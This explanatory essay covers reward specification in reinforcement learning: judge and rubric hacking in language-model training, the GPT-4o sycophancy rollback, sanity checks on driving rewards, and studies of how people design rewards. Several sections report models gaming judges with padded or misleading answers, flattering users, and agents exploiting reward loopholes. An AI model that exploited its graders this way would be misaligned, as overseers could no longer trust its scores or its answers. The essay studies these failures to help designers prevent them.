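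The rubric was also flawed, so a better judge did not solve the problem. After medical training with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues note that it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong.

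*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training on medical rubrics raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried. The paper attributes the decline to the way the rubric criteria are added up. In a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as the correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and the reminder is far easier to produce.

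Cutting the answers' length by 42% did not change the score on the doctors' criteria, so length does not seem to explain the loss. Grouping the same criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. To see why grouping helps, consider one of four equally weighted criteria, and suppose the model meets each of the other three half the time. Under a sum, meeting that criterion always adds a quarter of the total weight. In a group, it adds the whole weight, but only when the answer also meets the other three, so it adds an eighth on average. Adding a condition that voids a group, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, well above 26.0 but still below the untrained model's 54.1.

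Judges can also fail on questions with definite answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning easily exploits judges that were not specially trained to assess school mathematics. The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions, so a designer who looks only for strange output would miss them.

### A signal added to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely cause. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

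Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer gets the higher total once 0.3w exceeds 0.2(1 − w), which happens when w is above 0.4, even though the main reward itself hasn't changed.

The model had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy before release. The user trials could not replace one, because people who enjoy flattery give good ratings in a trial for the same reason they give a thumbs-up.

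### Testing a learned reward

Before training, a designer can have the reward model or judge score outputs of known quality, including correct answers, subtly wrong ones and junk. Overall accuracy on such a set is a poor guide to how exploitable the judge is. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges with accuracies of 93.3% and 97.9%. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening curly bracket as correct for 63% of mathematics problems, and models trained against it on hard problems exploited flaws like this in all three runs. The less accurate judge accepted the bracket for only 13%, and a model exploited that judge in one of three runs.

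A flaw in the judge matters only if the model being trained writes junk that exploits it, so Lyu and colleagues multiply how often the model writes each kind of junk by how often the judge accepts it. In a training step with 256 answers, junk that makes up 1% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards. Junk that makes up 4% and is accepted 30% of the time earns about 3.1, so the model should exploit it first even though the judge is better at catching it. In the 12 runs of the main experiment where models exploited a flaw, the product of the two rates identified the first flaw exploited every time, while the judge's error rate alone identified it in six.

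All of these takeovers happened on hard problems. Under GRPO, an accepted answer that is alone in its group of eight has an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.55 when six are accepted. The experiment was artificial in that the small model almost never wrote such junk by itself, so the researchers first trained it to do so occasionally. The product doesn't predict which flaw will replace the first one, so a designer should repeat the audit on later versions of the model. Christiano and colleagues had already found that judgements collected only at the start are not enough. In Pong, an agent trained on these sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

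Another test is to change an answer's length or tone while keeping its content, and see whether the reward changes. A plain paraphrase shows how much the score moves when only the wording changes. If a padded or more flattering version gains clearly more than the paraphrase does, training will probably produce padding or flattery. The designer can also change the content while keeping the length and tone, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did with an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases.

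| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, summed checklist | Change in reward, grouped checklist with voiding conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | about +1 | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Under the summed checklist, deleting the most important advice lowers the score by about as much as a paraphrase raises it, and mentioning one more item more than offsets the deletion. A designer could have predicted the result of training from these figures. The grouped checklist does better on every edit, but deleting the advice still lowers its score only a little.

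The designer should also keep a measure that training never uses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge were only more lenient by a fixed amount, the two scores would stay the same distance apart, so a training score that rises while the independent score falls is a reason to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training judge's score gave no indication of when to stop.

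One independent judge may not be enough. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judges compare answers to science questions without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model about 1% of the time and the other about 90%. An independent judge can also share the training judge's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against judges that reason before grading. The models did well with a separate gold-standard judge and on a popular benchmark by learning to write answers that mislead judges. People should therefore check some of the outputs themselves, with enough time and information to notice, for example, that a robot hand is in front of an object and not grasping it.

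A hidden measure also becomes less reliable each time the designer uses it to make a choice. Picking the best of 100 saved versions of a model by hidden score is a mild form of best-of-n sampling, so the winner's score will tend to be too high. Scoring the chosen version again on unused prompts and judgements gives a fairer estimate.

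## Does the reward rank outcomes as people would?

A designer can test a reward before training by calculating the returns of two imagined trajectories. If everyone agrees that one trajectory is better, its return should be higher. Knox and colleagues included this comparison in their eight "sanity checks", which they released in 2021 and revised for publication in 2023. They tried the checks on 19 papers about reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For ten of the papers, they worked out the full problem, mostly by writing to the researchers.

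| What the check looks for | A failure is | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping that may change the task | a fault | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| A ranking that differs from people's | a fault | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | a fault | 9 of 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| A loophole that agents learn | a fault | 1 paper described one |
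| A missing outcome | a fault | 10 of 10 missed at least one |
| An outcome counted twice | a warning | no count |
| Tuning by trial and error | a warning | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| An incomplete problem description | a warning | 9 of 10 |

The 2021 version treated a missing outcome as a warning, and the journal version made it a fault. The change makes sense because a reward that leaves out an outcome gives the same score to any two trajectories that differ only in that outcome. Designing a reward by trial and error is a warning because it may fit the reward to one learner. It may also explain why the survey found so few loopholes, since designers would have noticed and removed the obvious ones.

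The shaping check is whether the reward scores how the car drives as well as the results. If it does, the designer needs a safe method, such as potential-based shaping, or a persuasive argument that the shaping does no harm. One surveyed reward deducted points for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A penalty for fuel use could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. But people do care about fuel, and if the penalty is weighted correctly, it will be far smaller than the benefit of avoiding a collision. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely came with a separate statement of the task reward.

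Shaping is still common. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines rewards for progress and finishing with a reward for speed and a penalty for straying from the lane centre. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues retrained Roach, an earlier driving agent that is rewarded for matching a target speed set by hand-written rules. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward. Some agents learned to stay stopped at green lights and wait for the next red one.

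### A crash or a parked car

To check the ranking, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They presume that any suitable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car to a certain collision. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. Four of the nine are shown here.

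| Main terms of the reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres of progress (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Speed at every step, −100 for hitting a vehicle (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Closeness to a target speed, −1 for a crash (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| +1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision, −0.01 per step (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The second reward shows how this happens. At each step, which lasts a tenth of a second, the agent earns a reward equal to its speed in km/h. At 60 km/h, driving half of a 1 km route takes 300 steps and earns 18,000. The penalty for hitting a vehicle is 100, and a second spent in the opposite lane during the crash adds another 1,000. The collision penalty is larger than the reward for one step at 60 km/h, but the car earns it back in less than two-tenths of a second.

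Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds, but they expect other reasonable choices to give the same overall result. Under the second reward, driving for just two seconds and then crashing has a higher return than staying parked.

One of the seven rewards that favoured the crash comes from a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody. Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Without that reward, six of the remaining eight favoured the crash.

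Where the car is standing still also matters. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the same −10 for a collision, for leaving the road and for a dangerous stop. This sensibly makes stopping in traffic worse than staying parked, but it also makes a dangerous stop as bad as a collision, and few people would rank them equally.

### How many crashes are acceptable?

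A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still favour a car that crashes often. To test for this, take three outcomes: A is a crash, B is staying parked and C is a safe arrival. Staying parked is certain, while driving is a gamble that ends in C with probability p and in A otherwise. The *indifference point* is the value of p at which both choices have the same expected return:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

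Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{G(B)-G(A)}{G(C)-G(A)}$$

With returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when the probability p of arriving is 50/60, or 0.833. Driving therefore has the higher expected return as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash.

Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance. At the indifference point, there are p/(1−p) successful trips for each crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the route. For a route of length L, the distance per collision is

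$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{2}\right)L$$

On a 10 km route, this is (5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55 km.

Both of the surveyed rewards that passed the ranking check did badly here. The intersection reward has an indifference point of 0.835 on a route of about 20 metres, so a collision every 0.11 km is acceptable under it. Under the reward for driving through crowds, a collision every 1.02 km is acceptable. (The paper's appendix lists that reward's crash return as −515.71, but the formula gives about −2,342, which yields the 1.02 km figure.) Even under this stricter reward, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

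The comparison with human drivers is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and because a kilometre of intersections or crowds is more dangerous than a kilometre of ordinary road. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

A designer can also use the formula in reverse, to find the crash penalty that a safety standard requires. If the standard is the drunk teenager's rate of about one collision per 2,000 km, and a 10 km route earns 10 for arriving and 0 for staying parked, the reward for a crash must be about −2,000. If the standard is a sober driver of the same age, whom the paper treats as 37 times safer, the reward for a crash must be about −74,000.

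A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still favour very risky driving. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. A car earns 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints, which are about five seconds apart. With the collision weight they used for evaluation, a crash at v metres per second subtracts 1 + 0.1v. At 10 metres per second, and ignoring some much smaller terms, completing the route earns 2, staying parked earns about 0, and crashing halfway earns 1 − 2 = −1. That order is right, but if the only alternative to finishing is a crash halfway, driving has a higher expected reward than parking whenever the chance of finishing is above about one-third. At that indifference point, a car on this 400-metre route would have a collision about every 0.4 km.

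During training, Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random collision weight between 0 and 1, so that traffic would include both careful and reckless drivers. Under the same assumptions, the reward ranks the crash above staying parked for any weight below 0.5. This is acceptable for a car meant to be dangerous traffic, so the checks should apply to the weight meant for the final driver.

### Penalties that keep the car parked

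Harsh penalties can keep a beginner from practising, much as the Lego arm held its brick instead of trying to stack it. If the return is 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, an agent that arrives on 70% of its trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 from driving. It does better by staying parked, although a skilled driver would get almost 10.

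*DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents trained only with a penalty for collisions settled at speeds near zero. This is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems, because such a reward gives 0 both for staying parked and for arriving safely, so even a perfect driver would have no reason to set off. *DriveMind* also describes a closer example of the problem, in which a reward for smooth driving included large safety penalties that made the agent overly cautious.

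One response is to limit the penalty. In *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a car earns reward for distance, and a collision subtracts 20 points or half of what the car has earned so far, whichever is less. An untrained car therefore never loses reward overall by trying to drive, but a drive that makes some progress and then ends in a crash always ranks above staying parked.

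Knox and colleagues reply that a learner's lack of skill is no reason to change the task. The designer can give the agent a better starting policy, or use a lighter crash penalty as temporary shaping and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. If a crash initially counts as −10, the agent that arrives on 70% of its trips has an expected return of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 from driving, so it keeps practising. Once it arrives on 95% of trips, its expected return is still 7 under the full penalty of −50. They offer this as a proposal and leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass the checks.

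Jaeger and colleagues deliberately chose a light collision penalty. Their reward is the percentage of the route that the car completes at each step, reduced for lesser offences such as speeding. A collision ends the run and subtracts only one extra point, so that a beginner does not score lower by driving than by staying parked. A full route scores 100, a crash halfway scores 49 and a parked car scores 0, so the reward fails the ranking check by placing the crash above the parked car. On a 1 km route, the penalty would have to be 200,000 points to require 2,000 km of driving per collision.

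Yet their agent hit other vehicles only about a seventh as often as Roach did on the same benchmark. It had also trained on 30 times as much data, so the difference can't be attributed to the reward alone. Still, the result is unsurprising, because a crash halfway forfeits the other 50 points, so fewer crashes bring a higher return among policies that drive.

The reward cannot express that a car should sometimes stay parked, as a person might decide in a snowstorm. The benchmark's driving score has the same gap, since it multiplies route completion by a penalty for each infraction, so a parked car scores zero. This would matter on a real road, but it matters little in a simulator where the researcher has already decided that the car should drive.

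In a second simulator, Jaeger and colleagues changed the reward for another reason, and the change happened to correct the ranking. Each scene there lasted 15 seconds, even if the car finished its route early. Once it had finished, the car had no more reward to lose, and agents drove aggressively. Jaeger and colleagues therefore made 60% of the total reward a bonus for surviving, spread evenly over the scene. A car that stops safely at the start now earns about 60, and one that crashes halfway through the scene and the route earns about 50. But the indifference point is only about 0.21, so driving still earns more on average than stopping when nearly four attempts in five end in a crash.

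### Outcomes left out or counted twice

Knox and colleagues check for missing outcomes against a list: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. They judged that all ten rewards left out at least one, though they call this judgement highly subjective. For example, a reward for quick progress that ignores the passengers' experience does not discourage hard braking and sharp acceleration.

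Sisask and colleagues tested how cars behave when the reward has no term for yielding at stop lines or to pedestrians. In 63 tests, two cars approached a junction or roundabout, one of them from a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but in 59% of the tests the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed who yielded in only one test. At pedestrian crossings, the cars stopped for someone waiting at the roadside 39% of the time. The cars had learned to avoid each other, which the reward covered, but had not learned who had priority.

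This omission was partly deliberate. The map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and Sisask and colleagues did not want cars to stop at an empty junction. They also had no general rule for deciding whether a car had yielded, so they suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers.

A reward can also include an outcome but measure it too narrowly. The penalty for running a red light applied only when a car crossed a line painted across its own lane, so some cars drove around the line through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others occurred because the benchmark and the training simulator defined a violation differently.

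A reward's content may affect what an agent attends to. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared three driving rewards using the same network design and training data, and found that changing the reward changed how much weight the network gave to different parts of the scene. These weights are an uncertain guide to how a network makes decisions, but they could help a designer spot an outcome that the agent ignores.

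Adding a missing outcome means choosing how to measure it, which can be difficult. Suppose a designer measures progress as the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer the second taxi for their own commutes. Jaeger and colleagues' reward for route completion also scores the two taxis equally.

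Outcomes also come in different units, such as minutes, fines and injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest converting them all into money. Some conversions already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. A passenger's fright when the car brakes safely but late is harder to price.

The opposite problem is counting an outcome twice. A penalty for collisions and a charge for repairs both cover damage to the car in a crash. The designer can't drop either, because only the collision penalty covers injuries and only the repair charge covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the car, then removing the repairs part.

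The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* has a similar overlap between its progress and speed terms. When a car drives straight along its lane, both terms rise in proportion to its speed, so the designer can't tell from either weight alone how much the reward favours going faster. The overlap is only a warning, because the combined weight may still be right.

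*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another common term, a small bonus for every step without a collision. If the reward also penalises collisions, it counts them twice. A parked car also receives the same bonus as a carefully driven one.

### Discounts, steps and endings

A designer cannot check a reward without knowing its full definition, the discount factor, the step length and the conditions for ending a run. Only one of the ten closely studied papers fully stated all four, and one researcher did not know how long a step lasted in simulated time.

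With discounting, a reward that comes t seconds in the future keeps a share γ^(t/Δ) of its value, where Δ is the length of a step in seconds. Knox recommends calculating how long it takes for the share to fall to a tenth:

$$t = \Delta\,\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln \gamma}$$

| Discount factor, with steps of 0.1 s | A tenth is left after | A hundredth is left after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 s | 4.4 s |
| 0.99 | 22.9 s | 45.8 s |
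| 0.999 | 230 s | 460 s |

With γ = 0.99, a crash 23 seconds ahead counts for only a tenth of its penalty. If the designer halves the step length and keeps the same γ, a crash only about 11 seconds ahead is discounted that much. The total of any reward given at every step also doubles relative to a one-off penalty, because the car takes twice as many steps on the same drive.

Knox advises against discounting when defining a task that has an end, because people don't value outcomes this way and discounting makes the return harder to interpret. The learning algorithm can still use its own discount. Knox and colleagues calculated undiscounted returns for the survey, although nearly all the papers used a discount in training.

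Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount to make their agent hurry, since completing the route earns 100 points at any speed. The discount also makes their one-point collision penalty matter more. With γ = 0.99, ten steps a second and the agent's average speed of 16.4 km/h, a car far from the end of a 1 km route can expect only about 4.6 points of discounted future reward, so losing one point is substantial, though it would be negligible against the full 100.

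A rule that ends the run after a collision also acts as a penalty, whose size depends on how much reward remains. Without discounting, an agent on Jaeger and colleagues' route loses 91 points for a collision a tenth of the way along and 2 points for one at 99%, though the injuries could be the same. In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, a collision with another vehicle ended a car's run only if the car's collision weight was at least 0.5, so the most reckless cars, which had lower weights, could crash and continue collecting waypoints.

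Some learning algorithms also *clip* rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range, often −1 to 1, with the nearest limit. Knox warns about this with a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If a parked car earns 0 and the route is 10 km long, this reward favors driving over staying parked only if the car averages more than about 10 million km per collision. Clipping changes the collision reward to −1, which lowers the indifference point to 0.5 and the required distance to 15 km. The designer should therefore run the checks on the rewards the learner receives.

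### Beyond driving

The indifference test works for any task with a safe option and a gamble. Knox and colleagues suggest a video game in which a player can finish the level at once or look for more points and risk running out of time. If finishing at once earns 100, finishing with the extra points earns 150 and running out of time earns 0, the reward favours the gamble when its chance of success is above two-thirds. Suppose a question-answering program earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Its indifference point is 0, so guessing never lowers its reward. If a wrong answer earns -9 instead, the program should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

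Knox and colleagues left applying their checks broadly to other tasks for future work. Later researchers have developed the ranking check in particular. For example, Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient extends it from one pair of trajectories to many.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used preferences to choose between whole reward functions for a racing game. A language model wrote candidate rewards, and a model that can interpret images compared how agents trained on them behaved, with some human feedback. The method produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing program. But because rewards are evaluated through the behaviour of trained agents, the method can miss a wrong ranking that those agents have not yet exploited. Comparing the returns of chosen trajectories can reveal such an error before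 any agent exploits it.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* calls for automatic checking and suggests starting with programs that generate critical driving scenarios. These programs could supply many more pairs of trajectories than a designer would think of. People would still have to decide which trajectory in each pair is better and how much risk is acceptable.

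## Was the reward tuned to one learner, and does checking help designers?

Most designers test a reward by training an agent on it, then change the reward and retrain if the agent behaves wrongly. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 22 of 24 practitioners designed their most recent reward this way too. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings, so a designer who keeps whichever reward trains best may end up with one that suits only one learner or sets the wrong task.

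### Four numbers for a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues studied this in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world that Singh, Lewis and Barto had used to search for good rewards. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in the way. The agent has 200 steps, and on each one it moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

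A reward function for this world is a list of four numbers, [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The task score itself is the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 rewards by training ten Q-learning agents on each. They repeated the training with other discount factors and learning rates (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates), and each time ranked the rewards by how long the agents trained on them went without hunger during training.

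The rankings hardly agreed. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.12 means that two settings put 56% of pairs of rewards in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some of this disagreement may be chance, since an average over ten agents is rough and rewards with similar averages can easily change rank. Chance doesn't explain the extreme cases, which the researchers ran another 1,000 times. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] kept agents fed for about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 with a factor of 0.99.

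Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared Q-learning and three neural-network methods (DDQN, PPO and A2C) on 107 rewards that people had written. Of the six possible pairs of algorithms, only PPO and A2C had the same best reward, which was the plain task score.

The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] showed the largest gap, keeping agents fed for 232,055 of a million steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 steps with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The gap would be expected to shrink because this reward was picked as the most extreme of 107 cases, but the DDQN average was still about nine times the A2C average.

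### Thirty people write a reward

Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the top ten each got a $10 bonus. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. The first 12 people struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four one.

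To judge the final rewards, the researchers calculated the best policy under each and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy under the task score. This rules out the learning algorithm as the cause of a failure, leaving only the reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. The 16 that failed there are the 53% that Knox cites in the lecture on specifying aligned problems.

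Nobody needed to shape the reward, since all the available algorithms could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of the participants shaped it anyway. On average, they tried about four rewards each.

Knox also says in the lecture that 68% of participants overfitted their reward, meaning that they fitted it too closely to one learner. In the paper, this is 15 of the 22 people who tried several rewards and whose final choice worked on the easier maps, and those 15 are half of all 30 participants. Even 15 is a generous count, because a person counted as overfitting if any reward they had rejected beat their final one by at least 20,000 fed steps in a million with any of three algorithms. Someone who had rejected three rewards would therefore count if their final one lost any of nine comparisons.

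But some of the losses were very large. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged 138,092 fed steps with DDQN, but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 1,031.

### Scoring states instead of adding up

Most of the faulty rewards arose because participants scored each state by how good it was, without working out what the scores would add up to over a run. Participant 25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and deserved 1, that being both was worst and deserved −1, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The participant's reward was therefore [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

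Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the small grid. After drinking, the agent reaches the food and eats for ten steps before it gets thirsty.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.70 |
| Eat | 9 | 1.0 | 9.00 |
| Eat once more and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.00 |
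| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

An agent that stays at the water and drinks on all 29 steps earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.70, if constant drinking keeps thirst away. It never eats, so its task score is zero, but its return is more than three times as high. The trip in the table is also lucky, because an agent walking nine steps becomes thirsty on the way 61% of the time. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy under this reward is to drink forever.

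The lecture describes 83% of participants as using this short-sighted strategy. In the paper, 83% made comments that scored states by how desirable they were, but 30% commented that rewards accumulate. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least four of the 30 participants did both.

Noticing the problem did not always prevent it. Participant 23 warned that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty would collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. Yet this participant submitted the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives 0.5 for that state.

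People can write rewards, at least for some simple tasks. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked people without AI expertise to specify behaviour in such tasks, either by stating a goal or by assigning rewards. Participants did about equally well with both but strongly preferred goals. Nothing in those tasks happened by chance, whereas in Hungry-Thirsty the designer has to weigh a long walk against the risk of thirst.

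### When tuning is legitimate

Booth and colleagues, like Knox's lecture, recommend keeping the reward that defines the task separate from the one the learner trains on. Tuning the training reward by trial and error is then no worse than tuning a learning rate. A designer is justified in changing the task reward after finding that it ranks outcomes wrongly, but not merely because an agent learned badly.

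Separate rewards also make comparisons between algorithms fairer. Suppose a researcher tunes a reward for an algorithm with a new component, then removes the component and sees performance fall. The component may be useful, or the reward may fit the full version better. The researcher could help distinguish these explanations by tuning the learner's reward separately for each version, with equal effort, and comparing both versions on the task score.

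To find out whether a reward suits only one learner, a designer can train on it again with a second algorithm and a different discount factor, then compare the task scores. The new runs should include the hardest version of the environment. Eleven of the 30 participants wrote a reward that worked when the food was nearby but failed when it was far away.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) start from this difficulty in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. In their method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment without considering the others. The method treats each reward as evidence about what the designer wants and infers one common reward from all of them. Booth and colleagues see their own results as support for this approach, because their participants' rewards worked better as evidence of intent than as definitions of the task.

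### A score for the designer

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gives a designer feedback on a reward without training an agent. It is Kendall's tau between people's ranking of trajectories and the ranking by return.

Participant 23's reward is an example of what the score can detect. The table compares three runs, which all start at the water. All runs on the same map have the same length. In the long meal, the agent eats for ten steps, as before. In the short meal, it becomes thirsty after five steps, so it spends the remaining steps drinking.

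| Run | Steps fed | Return, food 3 steps away | Return, food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long meal | 10 | 11.35 | 14.05 |
| Short meal | 5 | 8.85 | 11.55 |
| Stays at the water | 0 | 8.50 | 14.50 |
| **Coefficient** | | **1** | **−0.33** |

When the food is nearby, the returns rank the runs in the same order as the number of steps fed, so the reward gets a perfect score. If it is far away, staying at the water earns the highest return. One of the three pairs then keeps its order and two are reversed, so the score is (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3. A designer who ranked runs only from the map with nearby food would not notice this problem.

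Muslimani and colleagues therefore advise choosing trajectories that differ clearly in behaviour, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 such trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200.

### Do designers do better with the score?

Muslimani and colleagues tested this with 11 practitioners. Each saw two Hungry-Thirsty rewards at a time and 12 ranked trajectories, and picked the reward that better fitted the ranking. The researchers then trained agents on both rewards, using three algorithms and a range of settings, to see which gave better results.

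Participants picked the better reward 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and more than half did no better than guessing. Showing them each reward's score raised this to 93%, and adding a plot of the two rankings raised it to 95%. The 41% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to the starting rate, and the score alone added 28 percentage points. Participants also reported less mental effort. They seemed to finish faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times excluded ranking the trajectories.

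The study's design made a good result likely. Participants were told that the ranking came from an expert, but it came from the task score, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better. A participant could therefore do well by picking the reward with the higher number. The study does usefully show that this number predicts which reward will train better agents, but it provides less evidence about whether people understood the rewards.

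*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (January 2026) set a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, all participants saw the return of each clip, so they could count how many pairs their reward ranked the same way as the researcher. Six also saw the coefficient.

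The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The one-sided p-value was 0.042, so a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the coefficient had no effect.

That is thin evidence. The control group had five people, with an average success rate of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. Because success rates must fall between 0 and 1, those figures are possible only if one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one of those four had also succeeded, the control average would have been about 0.40 and the difference would no longer have been significant.

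Both studies found effects in the same direction, and a single number plausibly helps someone who is balancing eight weights, but how much it helps is still very uncertain. Neither study tested the wider set of sanity checks for loopholes, missing outcomes or risk, so the case for those checks rests on the faults found with them in published rewards.

The coefficient also didn't save much work. People who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't. The researchers went on to let a program fit the reward, using a smooth version of the coefficient called Soft-TAC. For each pair, let D be the return of the preferred trajectory minus the return of the other. Training lowers the average of

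$$1-\tanh(\alpha D)$$

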